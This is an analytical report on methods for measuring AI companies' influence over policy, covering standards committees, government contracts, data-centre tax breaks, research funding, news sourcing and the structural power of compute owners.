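The fourth item would be the most valuable because national bodies submit comments under their country's name. A table of accepted comments could show that Ireland's comment was accepted without revealing that a company had written it. Outsiders can also comment during the final public consultation, but ETUC reported in December 2025 that JTC 21 would strictly limit the time for resolving comments. Researchers could check whether comments that need long discussion fail more often under these limits.

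Some of these records may not exist. The European Commission says the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The members' code of conduct also forbids them from revealing other participants' identities or employers without consent.

The Commission argues that releasing working documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also rejects applying the rules for its own expert groups, because those rules ban conflicts of interest and would therefore exclude AI companies and their expertise. These are reasonable arguments against publishing full drafts and excluding companies, but neither justifies hiding who employs each member.

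In April 2026, Anjinho noted in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the EU's top court had not decided whether the public has a right to see minutes and participant lists. The case record published with the European Commission's reply (2026) shows that the inquiry ended on November 25 with no finding of maladministration. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness.

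New legislation may increase transparency more than the inquiry did. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) describes a Commission proposal to replace the EU's law on standards, with new requirements on transparency and inclusivity. Parliament and national governments still have to agree on it. If the final law makes committees publish their members' employers and clients, researchers could settle the dispute over JTC 21's composition within days. They would still need the comments to learn whose proposals succeeded.

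## How can industry influence over public spending on AI be measured?

Governments also buy AI products, subsidise research and exempt data centres from tax. Researchers can often see who received the money, but not whether a company got it through political connections or because it had the best product. Economists have developed several tests for telling these apart, mostly for defence and construction contracts. The tests are harder to apply to AI because so few companies can supply the most capable models and chips.

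### Where to find the money

Public money reaches AI companies by six main routes, and no single US database covers them all.

| Route | Recent example | Where to look | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Up to $200 million each for four AI developers | Federal Procurement Data System, USAspending.gov | Classified work and most terms |
| Research programmes | Energy Department agreements with 24 organisations | Department announcements, then USAspending.gov | Benefits other than payments |
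| Subsidised computing | National AI Research Resource pilot, which gives researchers computing time | National Science Foundation project lists | What each supplier gains |
| Tax relief | State sales tax exemptions for data centres | State tax reports and annual accounts | Names of recipients |
| Loans | $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor that will supply Microsoft | Energy Department loan lists | Companies that benefit indirectly |
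| Equity stakes | About 10% of the chip maker Intel | Company filings to the securities regulator | What else the two sides discussed |

Contract records are the most detailed source, but the headline figure is usually a ceiling, the most the government can spend under the contract. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the Defense Department announced awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. The four ceilings total $800 million, but the department initially committed only about $2 million to OpenAI, or 1% of that company's ceiling.

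Cancelled contracts cause the same problem. In 2025 DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, announced that it had cancelled a $1 billion contract with the technology company Leidos. Washington Technology's *DOGE was government contracting's biggest story of 2025* (2025) reports that, according to the Federal Procurement Data System, the government had already committed more than $803 million. Cancelling the contract could therefore save at most about $200 million.

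The databases also contain little information about what companies agreed to do. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue to get the paperwork for the four AI contracts, and that many of the roughly 400 pages were heavily redacted. Some payments may appear under another company's name. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) states that the military has used a special version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through partner companies' platforms since March 2025.

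Low prices can also hide a company's importance. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their models for $1. Such deals barely show up in spending data, but they could make agencies dependent on a product before its price rises.

### Do politically connected firms win more contracts?

The simplest test compares connected firms with similar unconnected ones. In *The Lion's Share*, Ağca and Igan (2023) studied US defence contracts when more money became available. Firms that lobbied received about a third more than firms that did not. The gains went mainly to firms with limited ability to do the work efficiently and were concentrated in contracts that received less scrutiny. Both patterns suggest favouritism, though Ağca and Igan do not rule out merit entirely.

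A comparison without such details would be much weaker evidence. *Political Connections and Government Contracting*, an international study, found that employing former military personnel as managers raised the value of a firm's defence contracts by around 40%. But this increase may partly reflect former officers' better knowledge of what an army needs.

Another test is whether contract awards shift after a change of government. *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013) examines the 1994 election, when control of both chambers of Congress switched parties. Companies whose directors had ties to the winning party gained contracts, and those with ties to the losing party lost them. Merit is a less likely explanation for this shift, because an election doesn't make a company better at its work.

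However, a new government may also want to buy different things. NOTUS's *DOGE's Multibillion-Dollar Contract Cuts Are Hitting Blue Districts Hardest* found that only about 12% of the US-based contracts that DOGE cut were for work in Republican districts. But about half of all the cancelled contracts came from the closure of the US foreign aid agency, and most of those were in or around Washington, D.C., so the imbalance isn't necessarily evidence that the cuts were meant to punish Democrats.

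The third test is whether connected firms charge more or do worse work. *Political Connections and Allocative Distortions* (Schoenherr, 2017) uses all three tests. After Lee Myung-bak won South Korea's presidency in 2007, he appointed people from his old business school and his former employer to run state-owned firms, which award many public contracts. Fifty-nine private firms had chief executives from the same networks, and their yearly contract volume rose by the equivalent of 3% of their assets.

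Schoenherr also compared what the same private firm received from different state-owned firms at the same time:

effect of connection = change in awards from connected buyers − change in awards from other buyers

Suppose a company's awards rise by $20 million at agencies run by people from its network and by $12 million at similar agencies elsewhere. A better product should increase purchases by both groups, so only the $8 million difference suggests favouritism. In Korea, the increase in a private firm's contracts came from the state-owned firms whose new chief executive belonged to the private firm's network.

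Contracts between connected firms were also about 40 percentage points more likely to have problems such as delays or construction mistakes, and about 20 points more likely to rise in cost. The winning bids had looked normal, so a researcher who checked only the price at signing would have missed this.

Contracts signed just before a connected chief executive arrived were no more likely to go wrong, but their costs still rose more often. The poor work therefore seems to have come from choosing the wrong firms, and some of the extra cost from generous renegotiation.

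*Political Connections and Misallocation of Procurement Contracts* (Brugués and Giambra, 2020) found that politically connected firms in Ecuador charged higher prices and were less efficient. It estimated losses of up to 8% of the procurement budget.

Researchers studying AI contracts should track later amendments, missed deadlines and test results, because they can learn almost nothing from a $1 introductory price. They could also use Schoenherr's comparison between buyers, which doesn't require many AI companies.

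### When only a few firms can do the work

Concentration can produce the same pattern as favouritism. Suppose ten firms bid for a contract, and four of them have political connections. Only four of the ten can do the work, and three of those are connected. If an official chooses at random among the capable firms, connected firms win 75% of the time despite making up only 40% of the bidders. Comparing only capable firms removes the difference, because each has a one-in-four chance of winning.

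This is a serious problem for AI because the companies with the best models and access to the computing power needed to train them also tend to have the most lobbyists. Three kinds of record can help.

| Record | Expected if few firms can supply | Expected if officials favour a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Losing bids | Clearly weaker than the winner | As good as the winner, or better |
| Sole-source awards, made without competition | Officials name a capability that no rival had | A rival offered the same capability |
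| Terms drafted before the tender | Requirements follow the agency's task | Requirements narrow to fit one firm after it meets officials |

US contract databases usually show how many firms bid, but not who lost or why. Formal protests by losing bidders reveal some of this. Agencies must also publish written justifications for many sole-source awards, which researchers can check against what rivals offered at the time.

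A company's ability to do government work can also change over time. Anthropic needed 18 months of vetting to get clearance for top-secret work. If officials help one company through that process early, it may later be the only company able to bid, and a sole-source award will look justified.

Political connections do not easily explain the four defence awards in July 2025, which all had the same maximum value. Anthropic had just opposed a Republican plan to block state AI laws, and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had fallen out publicly with President Trump the month before. The most suspicious detail comes from a former Pentagon employee, who told NBC News that nobody had discussed xAI for the programme before he left in March. But xAI's models had improved quickly that year, so officials may have had a good reason to add it. A dated shortlist with test scores would help show whether they did.

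Programmes that pair national laboratories with AI companies are harder to judge. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which is meant to speed up science by combining the laboratories' data and computers with AI. The following month the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, AMD and all four winners of the defence awards. Such a broad group is little evidence of favouritism. The agreements were not contracts to buy anything, so researchers should look at which of the 24 the department later pays, and whether organisations outside the group had offered something similar.

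Payment records can miss much of what companies gain from public spending on AI. Under a $1 billion partnership that the US Department of Energy announced with AMD in October 2025, companies supply machines and capital, a national laboratory hosts the machines, and both sides share the computing power. To value the deal, a researcher would need to know what the site, electricity and computing time were worth.

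### What do tax breaks for data centres cost?

Most US states exempt servers, cooling systems and other data centre equipment from sales tax. A state with a 6% sales tax forgoes $600 million in revenue for every $10 billion of exempt equipment. This cost rises as more data centres are built, even if legislators do nothing. Many of these data centres also do work unrelated to AI.

Forecasts have been far too low. Bloomberg Government gives figures for Virginia, Texas and Illinois, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DATA SURGE* (2026) reports a revised estimate for Georgia.

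| State | Earlier figure | Later figure | What the figures compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | About $100 million | $1.6 billion | Early forecast and 2025 cost |
| Texas | $130 million | Over $1 billion | Early forecast and 2025 cost |
| Georgia | About $330 million | $2.5 billion | Two forecasts for 2026, published eight months apart |
| Illinois | $10 million | $370 million | Cost at the start and after four years |

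The figure for Illinois rose 37-fold from a starting point when the programme was new and had few users, while the table's other comparisons are between estimates and later estimates or actual costs. The size of the Illinois increase therefore does not show that companies have the most influence there.

A US accounting rule requires governments to report revenue they give up under tax agreements with companies. LeRoy and Tarczynska (2025) found that compliance was uneven in *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*, a report for Good Jobs First, a watchdog group that wants to end these tax breaks. As of April 2026, 14 states still did not disclose their losses, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Illinois has stopped publishing its annual figure.

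Virginia publishes the total tax savings for data centers but not which companies benefit or by how much, according to The Center Square's *Virginia Data Center Deals Lack Transparency, Watchdog Says* (2025). Without those details, researchers can't compare a company's tax savings with its lobbying. Annual totals also don't show how long the benefits last. The American Economic Liberties Project (2025) found that Indiana's can run for 50 years and Wisconsin's have no time limit.

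National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that these exemptions are ordinary tax treatment rather than subsidies, because states almost always exempt business equipment. This objection is fair where other industries get the same exemption on the same terms, but weaker where only data centres above a certain size qualify. Researchers could therefore report how much more tax relief a data centre gets than a factory buying equipment of the same value.

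Forgone revenue also overstates the loss if some data centres would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come without it. If that were still true, the state would have lost about $160 million of the $1.6 billion in 2025. But the estimate predates the AI boom, and companies now short of sites and power may be less willing to go elsewhere.

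How legislators act once they know what the incentives cost is better evidence of influence. In 2026, 28 of the 38 states with incentives considered cutting or ending them, according to Bloomberg Tax. Virginia's regular session ended without a budget because of a dispute over its exemption, and Ohio's governor imposed a moratorium. These cases show that companies have not kept the subject off the agenda. Researchers could compare which proposals passed in states with similar costs but different amounts of lobbying.

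### When a company falls out with its biggest customer

Companies can also lose public money because of politics. The clearest AI case began in late 2025, when the Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He warned that the department would otherwise label it a supply-chain risk (a supplier that might sabotage military systems) or might use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

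Several agencies cut off access within days, and the agency in charge of nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. Anthropic told the court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least ten times the ceiling on its defence contract. The forecast comes from the company's own lawsuit, and a judge suspended the measures in March. But if the forecast is even roughly right, most of the government's power came from its ability to scare away other customers.

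The courts then had to consider whether the government would have acted the same way without Anthropic's public criticism. In August the California court concluded that the government had not shown it would have. Nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, and the day after the formal designation, a senior official wrote to Anthropic that "we are very close here" on a new contract. This is strong evidence that the department did not see the company as a saboteur.

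In September, an appeals court in Washington disagreed, ruling 2–1 under a different law that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude to block authorised uses (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Thayer (2026) had similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military can't rely on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

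The government could hurt Anthropic, but its threats did not make the company drop the two restrictions, and Anthropic could not make the department accept them.

Each also depended on the other to some extent. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and by September the department was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But federal agencies still wanted Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with uses in cybersecurity (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*). Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to a version of Mythos because of the conflict (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). The time and money an agency needs to replace a supplier would be a useful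 measure of this dependence.

Two other disputes ended differently. After Trump threatened Musk's government contracts in June 2025, officials reviewed the contracts of his rocket company, SpaceX, and found that the government could not do without most of them, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. In August 2025 Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive. About two weeks later, Intel agreed to give the government a stake of about 10% in return for $8.9 billion that earlier programmes had awarded it. Suppliers seem safest when the government can't easily replace them, though three cases are too few to establish a rule.

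Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. Researchers could test whether this fear changed behaviour by comparing other developers' military contract terms and public statements before and after February 27. If those companies became more compliant and then won more work, researchers studying the contracts could easily mistake the government's power over the companies for the companies' influence over the government.

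## How can influence over the agenda and over expert opinion be detected?

*How Economic Resources, Lobbying Capacity and Group Type Shape Lobbying Influence* (2021) notes that many lobbying studies focus on policy outputs. These studies miss ideas that companies kept off the agenda. Companies may also shape officials' ideas through the researchers and journalists whom officials rely on. Researchers can look for both kinds of influence, but so far they have mostly recorded tactics that experts and reporters noticed, without measuring what those tactics achieved.

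### How to find options that nobody proposed

Suppose officials could reasonably consider ten rules for AI developers. Companies quietly discourage four of them, officials propose the other six, and companies defeat three of those. A researcher who works from the list of proposals will find that companies won half the time, although they prevented seven of the ten rules. Companies may also have shaped the proposals that officials made. Dür notes that a European directive can pass with little lobbying because interest groups had already influenced its contents before the Commission approved it.

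Researchers can use foreign law to find options missing from the US policy agenda. For example, they could list every duty that the EU's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models and check whether anyone has proposed each one in Congress. If no one has proposed a duty, hidden influence may be the reason, but the absence could also reflect differences between the EU's and the US's courts, parties and existing laws.

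Abandoned drafts are better evidence because they have dates. If an option appears in a consultation paper but not in the bill that follows, the researcher can check who contacted the drafters in between. But Dür warns that when lobbying happens behind closed doors, researchers may mistake a lack of records for a lack of influence.

Researchers can also look for public concerns that no bill addresses. Birhane and colleagues cite a UK survey in which 72% of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI, and they note that the UK government has delayed its AI bill. But the headline of the news report they cite attributes the delay to a wish to align with President Trump's policies, so companies may not have caused it. Researchers would do better to start from specific worries that people raise in answer to open questions, because a pollster's list of options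 can leave out the same ideas that are missing from a legislature's bills.

A rule that exists abroad, has public support and disappeared from a draft soon after companies objected would be a much stronger candidate for a case of agenda influence than a rule that meets only one of these conditions.

### What 17 interviews can show

Wei and colleagues did an early study of how AI companies influence US policy. In January and February 2024, they showed experts a table of possible mechanisms and asked what was missing and which mechanisms mattered most.

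| Mechanism | Interviews, out of 17 | An example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would lose an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be close to a "cool tech CEO" |
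| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Venture capital money for candidates |
| Information overload | 1 | Many companies commenting on NIST's risk framework |

Experts described several agenda-setting tactics. One AI ethics researcher said the focus on generating text and images allowed the use of AI in policing, the military and surveillance to be ignored. Other experts thought companies' voluntary safety commitments had set the terms for later regulation. Wei and colleagues add that such commitments can also do good.

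The counts show which mechanisms informed people considered important, not how often companies use each one or whether it works. The table the interviewer showed may have prompted some answers, but prompting alone wouldn't explain why agenda-setting came up 15 times and information overload only once.

The sample was small and not random, and it included nobody then working for a company that builds general-purpose models. Even a random sample of 17 would leave wide margins of error, from about 66% to 97% of experts for agenda-setting and from 36% to 78% for academic capture. The ranking may also be out of date. Experts named donations as important in only four interviews, and another predicted that they would become important. The first large AI super PAC network appeared the following year.

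### Asking insiders who has influence

Researchers can also ask people to rate how influential each organisation is. Political scientists call the result attributed influence. The method is cheap, and Dür points out that it can cover every channel of influence at once, including those that leave no records.

But it measures perceptions, and people have reasons to mislead. A trade association may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down so that opponents don't organise against it. In European trade policy, campaign groups say that business has far more influence than they do, while business lobbyists complain about the power of campaign groups. Outside experts have less reason to mislead, but Dür warns that they may generalise from a few prominent cases or repeat common beliefs, such as that big companies are powerful.

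Surveys that ask people to rate organisations' influence tend to favour visible organisations. If one AI company's chief executive testifies to Congress every month while a little-known trade association gets an audit clause deleted, most respondents will probably rate the company as more influential.

*Unpacking reputational power*, a study of ten political decisions in Switzerland, found that people attributed more power to organisations they worked with. Its results were otherwise reassuring, so researchers need not discard the reputational method.

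A survey on AI policy should cover one decision at a time and ask respondents what each company changed. It could also include a famous company that took no part in the decision, because a high score for that company would show that the survey is measuring fame rather than influence.

### What did Birhane and colleagues count?

Birhane and colleagues list 27 "mechanisms of capture" in five categories. The list drew on weekly meetings, held for over ten months, in which seven experts discussed news articles.

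| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials who join AI companies or own shares in them |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards through industry groups |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding or misinterpreting existing laws |
| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Funding research, hyping technology, playing down risks |

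The 249 instances came from 100 articles. The category on knowledge and public debate was one of the most common, appearing in 55 of the articles. Outside that category, the most frequent mechanisms were disregarding and misinterpreting laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

They also found 49 articles containing arguments that, in their view, companies and officials used to justify capture. The most frequent argument was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15), then appeals to the national interest, then appeals to competitiveness (12).

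The researchers conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency, but they do not claim to measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms affected regulation. Their counts can't support that conclusion, because an article that reports lobbying may describe lobbying that failed.

The choice of articles also strongly affected the results. The researchers drew 25 articles from a collection that colleagues had shared in a private forum, and 75 from Reuters coverage around three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and officials moving to or from companies appeared in 24% and 5%. The total of 249 therefore depends on how many articles came from each source. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100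 as stories published around these events, although the researchers selected only the Reuters articles that way.

Even the Reuters set leaned towards companies. A headline qualified only if it contained at least one of 17 terms. Nine of these were the names of technology companies or Elon Musk, and none was the name of a campaign group or trade union.

The study also has no comparison group. The Reuters articles averaged 2.3 mechanisms each. If the same method found 2.3 in articles about drug makers, AI companies would not be unusual. Campaign groups also lobby, meet officials privately and run public campaigns, but the researchers did not count how often they do.

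Several definitions include conduct that may be harmless or unrelated to regulators. Lobbying counts regardless of what the company asks for, and a company that complains of unfair rules can count as "playing victim". An alleged breach of privacy or copyright law also counts, even if no company tried to influence the officials who enforce it. Carpenter and Moss's test would not classify any of these as capture without evidence that the company had moved policy away from the public interest.

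The two people who independently coded each article often disagreed as well. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44 and none of the same for 35. They then settled their differences through discussion, which corrects some mistakes but can't remove assumptions that both coders share. One coder had labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a defence start-up as economic coercion of government. The team dropped the label and limited the category to explicit threats.

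The list is useful for deciding what to look for. A neutral count would need:

- a random sample of articles from several news outlets, including articles about other industries;
- the same definitions for companies, unions and campaign groups, with their names hidden from coders where possible;
- coders with different views of the industry, and a published measure of their agreement before discussion;
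- separate entries for what an organisation tried to do, whether policy changed and whether the change harmed the public;
- a record of failed attempts.

### Who pays for AI research?

Companies can also influence policy by shaping what experts study. Their share of AI research depends heavily on what researchers count. Industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, part of its annual AI Index. This figure shows who can afford to build models, but it shows little about who studies their effects. The index also has industry ties. Quartz reports that Google and OpenAI are among its supporters and that AI company employees wrote parts of it.

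Companies openly fund a much smaller share of academic papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share acknowledging industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year in the data. These figures are lower bounds because they count only acknowledged funding.

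Gnewuch and Ruas also cite an earlier study with a much higher figure. It found that 59% of papers in leading journals on the ethical and social effects of AI had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. The two results are compatible because a paper can have such an author without receiving company money itself.

Researchers in related fields often fail to disclose ties to industry. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 papers in leading journals for ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. It found that 49% had ties recent enough to require disclosure, but only 20% mentioned any tie. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that required disclosure. The most common tie was an earlier collaboration with company employees, which is weaker grounds for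 suspicion than a salary.

The true share could be higher. The researchers checked journal editors' CVs and found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which companies had funded the editors. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) also reports cases in which authors acknowledged industry funding but declared no competing interests. A study of AI papers should therefore check CVs and grant lists as well as authors' declarations.

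### Do officials rely on company research?

Researchers can measure how far company research reaches officials by counting its citations in policy documents. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that papers with industry ties had about twice the impact of other papers on average, and that policy documents cited them more often. They couldn't tell whether this was because of better data, company publicity or the prominence of the scientists.

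Citation counts also miss much of what officials read. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) examined a large database of policy documents and found that government documents were less likely to cite academic research than those from other organisations. An official may use a company's study without citing it, or hear its results in a meeting.

A fairer measure would compare a company's share of citations with its share of the relevant research. If companies write 20% of papers on testing AI models but receive 40% of the citations in government reports, officials cite them at twice the expected rate. The reason could be bias, or company papers could be better. Tran and colleagues' counts of sources in public comments can't show which, because they cover the evidence officials receive, not the evidence officials use.

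AI companies' safety research is widely cited. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six US universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for this work than any of the universities.

### How to tell expertise from bias

Strauss and colleagues found that companies did more research on testing models and adjusting their behaviour before release than on harm once people were using them. Only 4% of company papers addressed high-stakes problems such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses. They think commercial incentives are partly responsible, but the figure for universities was only 6%, so incentives within companies can't explain most of the neglect of these problems. Strauss and colleagues also say that outsiders lack data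 on how people use AI products, which probably explains some of the universities' neglect.

The social media study found a clearer difference between topics. Industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. This fits the suspicion that companies direct attention towards users' choices and away from their products. However, Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that companies may have changed scientists' priorities or supported scientists whose priorities already suited them.

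Comparing the same researchers' work before and after they receive company money would show whether the money changed it, but would miss influence that works by selection. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that companies can support people whose sincere beliefs match their own. Officials then hear more from one side, even though nobody has changed their mind. To detect this, researchers could compare funded applicants with similar applicants whom the company rejected, and see who later testifies or joins advisory boards.

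Explaining why company-funded and independent studies reach different results requires a separate check. Suppose eight of ten company-funded studies find that a safety test works, compared with four of ten independent ones. The companies' researchers may be biased, or they may understand the models better. To help distinguish these explanations, both groups can run the same test on the same model. If they still disagree about what counts as success, expertise is a less likely explanation. If the difference disappears, better access probably caused it.

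### Whom do journalists quote?

Birhane and colleagues cite two studies of news coverage. In one, of 1,000 articles, company representatives were by far the most quoted sources on AI, and no one from civil society was among the top 25. In the other, 67% of the people quoted in *The New York Times*' AI coverage came from commercial technology companies and 6% from civil society.

These are large gaps, but reporters covering a new product will naturally quote the company that made it. A more informative measure would count only stories about regulation and record whether reporters checked companies' claims or quoted anyone who disagreed. Companies can also be quoted without being believed, and some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees observed that many news outlets are strongly critical of technology companies.

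Counting academics as independent could make news coverage look more balanced than it is. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* notes that more AI academics are becoming affiliated with companies, with unclear effects on what they say in public. Researchers should record each source's employer and funding at the time of the interview, then check whether affiliated and independent academics answer the same questions differently.

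### Whose interests do warnings about AI serve?

People who worry about industry influence disagree about which message the industry wants officials to hear. Some think warnings of catastrophe serve the largest developers, because they justify licences and safety duties that smaller rivals can't afford. Such warnings may also advertise how powerful a company's models are. Others think the industry wants officials to hear that the risks are exaggerated and that regulation would hold back innovation.

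Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed were closer to the second view, fearing that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two doubted that it was happening. They argued that developers had not yet made their products commercially successful, which is no longer true, and that rules would add little to the barrier already created by training runs costing billions of dollars.

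Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some accusations that rivals are seeking strict rules for their own benefit, including Andreessen Horowitz's, because the accusers have an interest in avoiding regulation. But one former congressional staffer thought a large company might want the law to require what it already does, so that competitors would bear the same costs. Another expert believed some companies sincerely put public safety first.

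Birhane and colleagues' list can't settle the dispute because it includes both hyping AI's abilities and playing down its risks as mechanisms of capture. Coders could therefore count both a company that warns of disaster and one that dismisses the danger. An argument can also help a company whether or not it is true.

Some observations would favour one account over the other.

| What to observe | If warnings mainly protect large companies | If denying risk is the industry's main strategy |
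|---|---|---|
| Requests in private | Duties that smaller rivals can't afford | Fewer duties for everyone |
| An exemption for small developers | Companies that warn of risk oppose it | Companies still oppose the rule after legislators add it |
| Unfavourable research results | Companies publicise dangers that would justify costly rules | Companies withhold evidence of danger |

Both accounts could be right about different companies. Researchers should also record a company's statements about risk separately from its position on each rule, because a company can take a risk seriously and still oppose a badly written bill.

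The available evidence is mixed. Anthropic's leaked draft bill includes a $500 million revenue test, the same figure California's SB 53 uses to exempt smaller developers from its heavier duties. A company trying to keep small rivals out would have little reason to include such a test. However, the draft could still burden large competitors whose practices differ from Anthropic's.

The most revealing test would be a strict rule that applied only to the largest developers. A company whose warnings were sincere should support such a rule despite the cost of complying, while a company that wanted protection from small rivals would gain nothing from it. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, was close to such a rule. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement and then gave the bill cautious support. OpenAI opposed it, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress in 2023 to license powerful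 models. OpenAI's opposition counts against the idea that it wanted strict rules of any kind, but it doesn't prove that Altman's request was insincere, because the company said it preferred federal regulation.

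## Does owning compute bring influence without lobbying?

A company with structural power may not need to persuade anybody, because officials already expect a rule to drive away investment. This power leaves no lobbying report or meeting record, so claims about it are easy to make and hard to disprove. Researchers can test such a claim by examining its premises separately, and several of those premises are doubtful for data centres.

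### From investment to influence, step by step

In 1977 the political scientist Charles Lindblom wrote of the "privileged position of business". Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, sees an example in how the government of Brandenburg, a German state, dealt with Elon Musk after Tesla opened a factory there. Lindblom went further in a 1982 article, "The Market as Prison". According to Farrelly (2007) in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, he argued that governments can't order people to invest or hire and have to induce them instead, so many reforms bring automatic punishment, such as unemployment, without any company planning it.

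Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

1. Officials need growth, tax revenue and working public services.
2. A few companies supply much of the investment and computing that these depend on.
3. Officials expect strict rules to drive the investment away.
4. They therefore drop or soften rules before anybody asks.

In its simplest form, officials hold back when

q × L > B

where q is the chance, in their view, that the rule drives investment away, L is what they would lose, and B is what they would gain from the rule. Suppose a planned data centre would pay a county $20 million a year in tax and officials put q at 0.5. They will give up the rule unless it is worth more than $10 million a year to them. Because q is a belief, a bluff can work as well as a real plan to leave.

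L may be smaller than the size of the investment suggests. A data centre employs few people once it is running, and nearby residents worry about electricity, water and noise. County officials have to answer for these problems even when national officials can point to higher growth.

The second step leaves out what companies need from governments. *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (Culpepper, 2016) describes structural power as mutual, because large companies depend on markets that states regulate. Compute owners also need permits and grid connections. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, so American officials could harm these companies a lot.

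The third step is weakest for data centres that already exist. A company can move its chips but not the building or the grid connection, so after construction it can only threaten to invest elsewhere next time. In 1971, the economist Raymond Vernon described a similar shift in bargaining power for foreign companies that had sunk money into mines and oil fields.

Moving a data centre also doesn't help a company escape rules on AI models. The EU's AI Act covers models sold in the EU no matter where developers trained them. Farrell and Newman (2015) argue in *Structuring Power* that regulators and companies can both change exit options, either by extending a jurisdiction's reach or by changing the rules elsewhere. New York did something like this when it brought its AI law closer to California's, which gave developers less to gain from choosing one state over the other.

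Finally, public hostility raises B. If voters dislike data centres, an official may gain by defying the companies that build them. Business often loses political fights. *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (Culpepper, 2015) notes that earlier scholars struggled to reconcile these defeats with the state's supposed dependence on investors. The inequality above allows for defeats, but researchers must estimate q, L and B before they know the outcome. Otherwise they could adjust the numbers to explain any result.

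### Who owns AI compute?

The research group Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips from company accounts, analysts' reports and data on large data centres. It converts chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many operations per second. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. It estimates that Chinese companies together held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad, and that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle held a combined 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

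A standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

When shares are measured in per cent, H is 10,000 for a single owner and close to zero for thousands of tiny ones. The US Department of Justice treats markets with an H above 1,800 as highly concentrated when it reviews mergers.

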